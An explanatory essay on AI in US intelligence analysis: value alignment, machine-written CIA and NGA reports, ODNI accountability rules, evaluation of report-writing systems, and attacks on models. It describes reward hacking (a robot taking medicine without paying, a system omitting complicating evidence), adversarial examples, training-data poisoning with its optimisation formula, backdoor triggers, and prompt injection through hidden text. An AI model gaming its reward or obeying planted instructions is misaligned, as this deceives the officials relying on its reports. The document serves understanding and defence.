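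Riedl did not think programmers could write the values as fixed rules. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, for example, forbid harm but don't define it, so a robot could not tell whether psychological harm counts. Riedl turned instead to reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and receives a reward when it behaves appropriately.

Rewards cause problems too, because people seldom say exactly what they mean. A robot told to pick up medicine from the store might follow the instruction literally and take it without paying, since paying earns nothing if the reward depends only on coming back with the medicine. Riedl added that these systems learn only as much about their surroundings as they need to get the reward, so more practice at the same errand wouldn't help. Similarly, an analytic system rewarded according to how clear officials found its reports might learn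 to leave out evidence that complicated the story.

Chellappa asked whether the robot or the human should answer for the theft. Riedl said that questions like this were why the legal system had to play a role in AI.

Riedl proposed teaching machines with stories. Fables, novels, television and films implicitly carry the values of the culture that produced them. From enough stories about a visit to a pharmacy, a program could learn that customers ask, pay and leave, in that order. But collections of stories on a single topic are hard to assemble, and stories found on the internet don't always tell events in the order they happened. Riedl also said that different cultures would need different agents, which raises the question of who decides what a system learns from.

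In the capability tables, Riedl wrote that there were "no examples of aligned agents except in toy worlds". Language models trained on large amounts of text can now explain that customers pay for medicine. Acting reliably on such knowledge is harder, and the US government still treats it as a research problem. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, requires the AI that national security agencies adopt to be steerable, meaning that people can shape its internal behaviour to pursue a given set of objectives. It also orders the agencies to prioritise research on how to achieve this.

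The government and a supplier are now in dispute over Riedl's question of who decides. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports that early in 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to relax its rules against using its tools for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The defense secretary designated its products a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase them out. Anthropic challenged the move in court. Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said without naming Anthropic that the agency could not let "the whims of a single company" constrain its use of AI. The June memorandum directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable a system they depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

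### Machine-written products at the CIA and NGA

In 2024 the CIA's public example of how it used language models was OSIRIS, a platform that summarises open-source material and lets users ask questions through a chatbot. The Aspen Institute (2024) cautioned that OSIRIS did not produce analytic products.

Ellis said in April 2026 that the CIA had used AI in 2025 to generate an intelligence report for the first time in its history. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) adds that no human was involved, a claim Defense One does not attribute to Ellis. Neither outlet reported the report's subject or whether anyone checked it before it went out, so it is hard to tell how far it went beyond the automatic reports that Xpress contest entrants had produced by 2018.

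Ellis's plans for everyday work are clearer. Within two years, he said, the CIA would build AI "coworkers" into all its analytic platforms. They would help to draft key judgements, edit for clarity, compare drafts with the agency's standards, and flag trends for analysts to review. He said the software "won't do the thinking for our analysts". But key judgements are the conclusions of an intelligence report, and drafting a conclusion involves some of the thinking. An analyst who starts from the machine's draft has to notice omissions as well as errors. Ellis expected officers to be managing teams of AI agents within a decade.

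His director put more weight on the human role. In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*, Ratcliffe (2026) said the CIA would take "smart risks" with the technology and correct course as it went, but that "only people can decide which path to follow".

NGA already distributes products that no person has worked on. Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'* quotes Whitworth on the standard border the agency puts around them, which carries the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). Software fills in the label automatically, showing whether a machine interpreted the image or only distributed the result. Whitworth said that commanders, the defense secretary and the president needed this information to assess the product and ask further questions. That moves some of the checking from the agency to the reader. He said a human may still need to double-check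 products used for targeting, warning and the safety of navigation.

### Who answers for the result

The most specific rules are in ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a directive to all the intelligence agencies. Staff remain responsible for analysis and decisions that draw on AI, and they must be able to challenge, reject or replace its recommendations. Agencies must tell recipients, for instance with a watermark, when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive. This rule has exceptions for operations, security and the protection of sources and methods, so a missing label doesn't prove that a person did the work.

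The directive also says that AI should, where relevant, let staff follow the community's analytic standards, ICD 203. The Belfer Center (2024) suggested it might be time to re-examine those standards, which were written when analysts routinely used databases but not today's AI tools.

Part of the policy framework around the directive has since been rescinded. A 2024 White House policy, reproduced in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, barred agencies from distributing analysis based solely on AI output without sufficient warning to the reader. The June 2026 memorandum rescinded that policy's parent document, National Security Memorandum 25, "and associated guidance", and gave officials 90 days, until early September, to issue a new policy on the use of AI in national security systems. The 2026 memorandum keeps commanders and agency heads accountable for lawful use and for civil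 liberties, but contains no labelling rule. EPIC, a privacy group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that nothing in the memorandum replaces the old list of prohibited uses. ODNI's labelling requirement remains in its own directive, which the memorandum does not name, although the directive takes its minimum risk practices from the rescinded policy.

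This kind of accountability assumes that the analyst can still judge the work. In *AI and expertise*, Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes intelligence as decision-makers delegating their senses and sense-making to an agency. An analyst who has software write the first draft delegates the job again, but the directive still holds her responsible.

Ellis and Whitworth justified the new tools mainly by speed and the volume of data. Neither is reported to have offered a comparison of analysts' judgements with and without the tools, which Pirolli's programme would have required. In *Sensemaking and AI 2026*, a research workshop outline, Russell, Koesten and colleagues (2026) warn that relying more on automated tools can degrade people's own ability to make sense of information. They present this as a reason for research and give no measurement of the effect.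 If they are right, the reviewers the rules depend on will get worse at reviewing as the software does more of the drafting.

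## Checking machine-made products and guarding against deception

ODNI hoped that software could also do some of the reviewing, which requires defining a good product. The speakers mostly discussed the narrower problem of how to test the components that find objects, faces or words.

### The evaluation panel

Hoogs's panel on evaluation included Jason Duncan of MITRE, Fiscus of NIST and Fergus of Facebook. Kitware reports that they focused on combining evaluation with annotation, which means marking the right answers in data. For example, to score a program that detects people entering a building, testers need footage with every entry already marked. Kitware was doing this for IARPA's surveillance programme, DIVA.

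The panel's forecasts in the National Academies tables also cover data labelling. Within three to five years, it expected open-source annotation tools and large labelled data sets that resembled operational data, particularly data sets combining several media. It also expected semi-automated labelling, in which software proposes labels and people correct them.

Semi-automated labelling saves work but can bias a test. Suppose a video shows 100 vehicles, the labelling software finds 90, and reviewers check only those 90. If a better program finds all 100, the extra ten would be counted as false alarms. Reviewers can estimate how many vehicles the software missed by searching a sample of the footage without using its labels.

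None of the panel's entries deals with judging a written report.

### What makes a good test

Ellen Voorhees of NIST came closer to a general answer. Her institute runs community evaluations, in which many research groups test their systems on the same task, with the same data and scoring rules. Its retrieval group has run such evaluations since 1989 and began a series on video, TRECVID, in 2001 (Soboroff, Awad and colleagues, *Evaluating Multimedia and Language Tasks*, 2020).

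According to the National Academies, Voorhees defined a good evaluation task as an abstraction of a real one. It must keep the important aspects of the real task, and researchers must be able to control it well enough to understand what causes a system's performance. Its scores must predict which systems would do better in practice and, ideally, show where a system went wrong. The task must also be hard enough to teach researchers something.

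Tests of report-writing systems are hard to make both controlled and realistic. If every system gets the same 1,000 articles, researchers can trace a missing fact to an article the system overlooked. But a real analyst also has to decide what to look for, and some of the evidence arrives late or never.

Voorhees acknowledged that community evaluations can take money and time from other work and can lead to overfitting, in which developers tune a system to the peculiarities of a data set. For example, if most of the missile launchers in the data set stand on sand, a program can raise its score by learning to recognise sand.

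Hoogs had raised a related problem in his own talk, according to the National Academies. To publish, vision researchers needed either the best score on an established data set or an interesting new data set. He warned that the published results would not carry over to operational data if the training data differed too much from real-world data.

One way to guard against overfitting is to test software on data its developers have not seen. In 2019, *ActEV Sequestered Data Leaderboard, 16 hrs MEVA annotations and WACV workshop* announced a NIST contest on surveillance video in which entrants submitted their software and NIST ran it on hidden footage. This makes it harder to tune a system to the answers, but the footage can still differ from what an agency collects.

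Secrecy can also drive researchers away. Hoogs told Voorhees that computer vision researchers had historically not used TRECVID's data because of its restrictions. She replied that the restrictions didn't apply to every part of TRECVID. At a follow-up workshop, Hoogs complained again that journals and conferences often rejected papers based on closed data because reviewers couldn't evaluate the methods (Casola and Ali, 2019, *Robust Machine Learning Algorithms and Systems for Detection and Mitigation*). The surveillance contest met part of this objection by publishing 16 hours of training annotations while keeping the test footage hidden.

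Peter Pirolli asked Voorhees whether it would make more sense to study the tasks, and how people and machines interact, than to concentrate on system metrics. She said that evaluating systems taught the community important things about the technology, but acknowledged that other research questions remained open.

Pirolli's point matters most when an analyst will use the output. A program that makes the same mistakes as the analyst may help her less than a weaker program that makes different ones, and a test of the software alone can't show this. At the follow-up workshop, Rama Chellappa described an experiment that compared face recognition algorithms with forensic examiners and with people exceptionally good at recognising faces. The researchers needed Voorhees's kind of measurement to learn that the best algorithm performed much like a forensic examiner, and Pirolli's kind to learn that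 combining human and machine judgements gave more accurate results.

### The standards analysts already had

At the time of the workshop, ODNI's 2015 version of Intelligence Community Directive 203 defined good analysis for the intelligence agencies. The directive requires analysis to be objective, timely, independent of political considerations and based on all available sources. It also sets nine tradecraft standards. Among other things, analysts must describe how credible their sources are, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions, and consider alternative explanations.

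The directive also ties words to probabilities. "Likely", for instance, means a chance of 55 to 80 per cent, so evaluators can check a system's use of the word against what happens. If a system calls 100 events likely and only 40 happen, it is using the word wrongly.

ODNI's statement of task referred to "analytic tradecraft", but the speakers made little visible use of these standards. The directive does not appear in the capability tables or the account of Voorhees's session, and it has no entry in the National Academies' *Acronyms*. Most of the performance figures in the proceedings are accuracy rates for components, such as Chellappa's for face verification. An agency could produce a report using only accurate components and still fail to consider an alternative explanation.

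Officials at ODNI were elated by a 526-word report on military uses of AI, entered in the agency's Xpress contest, because an algorithm had written it. The report fell far short of the standards, and InsideHook's *This Intelligence Report Was Written by an Algorithm* describes it as a jumble that would appal a news editor. The officials' reaction was reasonable for an experiment, but it did not mean the report was ready for a policymaker.

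### How machine-written reports are scored now

For years, researchers scored machine-written summaries mainly by counting the words and phrases they shared with a summary written by a person. This method takes little effort, but it gives nearly full marks to "the fleet has not left port" when the correct sentence is "the fleet has left port".

In *On the Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reports* (2024), Mayfield, Yang and colleagues proposed checking a report's content directly. Assessors first write questions, with acceptable answers, covering the facts that any good report on the subject must contain. They then check which of these facts the report includes and whether each cited document supports the claim it is cited for. In 2025, the RAGTIME track at NIST's Text REtrieval Conference had systems write reports, with citations, from news stories in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian.

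In an invented example, an official asks whether a navy is preparing its ships to sail. Assessors decide that a good answer needs six facts: two frigates arrived, fuel trucks entered the dock, the navy cancelled leave, the port closed to fishing boats, the government denied any plans, and the navy holds an exercise every May. The system writes five sentences, each with one citation.

| Sentence in the report | Required fact? | Does the cited document support it? |
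|---|---|---|
| Two frigates arrived on 3 May. | Yes | Yes |
| Six fuel trucks entered the dock the next day. | Yes | Yes |
| The navy has cancelled leave. | Yes | No, it concerns another base |
| The port opened in 1962. | No | Yes |
| The ships will sail on Friday. | No | No, it gives no date |

The report covers three of the six required facts, or 50 per cent. Three of its five citations support their sentences, or 60 per cent. If a fact counts only when its citation supports it, coverage falls to two out of six, or 33 per cent. Evaluators need to measure both coverage and citation support, because a system could get a perfect citation score by writing one easily supported sentence, or mention every required fact without any evidence.

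Weighting every fact equally can still hide the worst mistake. The annual exercise is an innocent explanation for everything in the report, but leaving it out lowers the system's score no more than leaving out the fishing boats. A reviewer applying Directive 203 would object much more strongly to the missing exercise. Assessors can give such a fact extra weight only if they know beforehand that it matters, and for a new crisis nobody has yet listed the facts that matter.

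NIST has also tested whether machine-written text can pass for a person's. In its pilot, some teams generated summaries and others built detectors to distinguish them from human ones. Some generators could deceive most detectors, while some detectors could spot the output of almost all generators. NIST (2025) plans to test next whether text is believable, leaving factual accuracy to later stages. Accuracy matters more to an intelligence agency, because a false report, however believable, is worse than an awkward true one.

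### Sources that lie

A report with a perfect citation score can still be false. If a hostile government plants an article saying that the frigates are leaving for repairs, a system that quotes and cites the article correctly gets a perfect score for that sentence.

Tom Dietterich, who gave a plenary talk at the 2017 workshop, expected software to detect biased and untrusted sources automatically within three to five years. He put the harder task of forming and testing hypotheses about a source's reliability on his long-term list. A detector might flag a website because it resembles known propaganda outlets. To test a hypothesis, such as that the site is accurate about shipping but false about casualties, the software would have to look for evidence. Dietterich gave no accuracy figure for either forecast, so it is hard to say how well software would have had to detect these sources to fulfill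 the first one.

He also expected progress within three to five years on "open category classification", in which software recognises when an object belongs to none of the known classes. His long-term list included defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a model fail. Chellappa similarly forecast "limited robustness to adversarial data" in the short term and methods for dealing with such data later.

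In his exchange with Rao about security, Rodriguez also said that adversaries could easily extract information about a trained model's training data from the model, according to the National Academies. An agency that trained a model on secret images could therefore reveal something about them by letting outsiders use the model, even if it never released an image.

### The Berkeley workshop

The follow-up workshop on "quality concerns", which ODNI also funded, met in Berkeley on 11 and 12 December 2018. Its National Academies statement of task covered how to assess the accuracy of machine-generated products, how to ensure that they compared favourably with trained analysts' work, how errors spread through a system, and how to respond to manipulated inputs.

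Guarding against deception took up much of the programme. The planning committee's name still referred to the quality of analytic products, but the proceedings' title refers to attacks and anomalies. The National Academies' *Workshop Agenda* lists Michael Jordan, Ruzena Bajcsy and Dawn Song of Berkeley as plenary speakers, and none of the talk titles mentions written reports or a comparison with analysts. The workshop covered how an opponent could corrupt the evidence in much more detail than the quality of the products.

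Anish Athalye of MIT described how changes too small for a person to see can alter what a network recognises. A simplified model shows why this is possible. Suppose a program multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values, which run from 0 to 1, by a weight of either +0.1 or −0.1, and reports a tank if the total is above zero. An attacker moves every pixel by 0.01, up or down depending on the sign of its weight. The total changes by

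10,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 10.

Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically change the total by only about 0.1. A real network is more complicated, but attackers can calculate whether to raise or lower each pixel's value much as engineers calculate how to adjust the weights in training.

Changing the camera angle or the light can make such an attack fail. To overcome this, Athalye optimised the alteration over many possible angles and conditions at once. He showed an object with an altered surface texture that a model misclassified however he rotated it. Casola and Ali also report his warning that attackers don't need to see inside a model, because they can estimate the right changes by sending it many images and watching the results.

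Tom Goldstein of the University of Maryland explained how to attack the training data instead. The attacker starts with a picture of a frog, *b*, and wants the network to mistake a particular aeroplane, *t*, for a frog. If *f* is the part of the network that turns an image into a list of features, the attacker looks for an image *x* that minimises

‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*t*)‖² + β‖*x* − *b*‖².

The first term makes the new image resemble the aeroplane to the network, the second keeps it looking like the frog to a person, and β sets the balance between them. Someone checking the training set would correctly label the image "frog". When engineers retrain the network's final layers with this image, the network learns to associate the aeroplane's features with the label "frog", and it then misclassifies the unaltered picture of the aeroplane. In one of Goldstein's examples, a single poisoned image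 was enough, but several were needed when the whole network was retrained.

Rao explained that attackers can poison a model so that it performs well on standard test samples and fails only when the input contains a hidden trigger. This makes pictures collected from the internet risky as training data. It also weakens the tests that Voorhees described, because a poisoned model could win a community evaluation. The best methods for finding the trigger required training data that the defender already trusted.

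Terry Boult of the University of Colorado reported some progress on Dietterich's problem of unknown objects. An ordinary classifier divides its confidence among the classes it was trained on, so it may label an unfamiliar vehicle a tank because "tank" fits better than "truck". Boult's OpenMax system can label an image "unknown" when its internal features are too far from those of familiar examples. But his team built an attack that matched those features. In a test against a face recognition system, the attack succeeded more than 99 per cent of the time, and training on attacked images made no difference.

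Other speakers discussed faked pictures and videos. Matthew Turek ran DARPA's MediFor programme, which looked for inconsistent pixels, violations of physics such as shadows pointing the wrong way, and conflicts with other evidence about the same event. Combining these signs improved detection considerably, although video remained difficult. Hany Farid of Dartmouth College showed how shadows revealed that a video of an eagle snatching a child was fake. He called 99 per cent accuracy terrible, because it would let one fake video in 100 through. False alarms are also a problem. If one video in 1,000 is fake and the detector is right 99 per cent of the time on both real and fake videos, about ten of every 11 videos it flags will be real.

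The speakers disagreed about how much the attacks on classifiers mattered in practice. Athalye said that attacks were outpacing defences and that many published defences had failed. Chellappa replied that many of the problems could disappear if a forensic examiner worked alongside the algorithm. He acknowledged that his own defence, Defense-GAN, was only partially robust, at 55 per cent accuracy.

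Chellappa's remedy works best where agencies need automation least. An examiner would notice if software called an aeroplane a frog, but she is much less likely to notice an aircraft that the software failed to flag among thousands of images. If the agency sends out the result without human review, as NGA now does with some products, nobody will notice either mistake in time.

### Instructions hidden in documents

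Defences for image classifiers have improved since 2018, mainly because developers train models on images altered to fool them. This training usually makes the models somewhat less accurate on ordinary images, and it is less reliable against kinds of alteration that the developers didn't anticipate.

Language models have introduced a different weakness. A model that summarises documents receives both the user's request and the documents as text, so it can treat part of a document as a request. An opponent could publish an article with a line, in white letters on a white background, telling any AI system to describe the naval exercise as routine. A person reading the page would not see the line, but the model might follow it.

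Developers train models to ignore instructions hidden in documents, screen documents for them, and restrict what a model can do after reading untrusted material. These measures stop many simple attempts, but attackers who study a particular defence can often get around it. No general method guarantees that a model will ignore every hidden instruction.

Restricting what the model can do is the most dependable of these measures against theft, since a program that can't send messages can't send secrets to an opponent. It protects the report itself much less. A restricted model can still follow an instruction to leave out one paragraph, and every remaining sentence can still have a correct citation. To find the omission, someone has to compare the report with the original documents, which takes up some of the time the software was meant to save.
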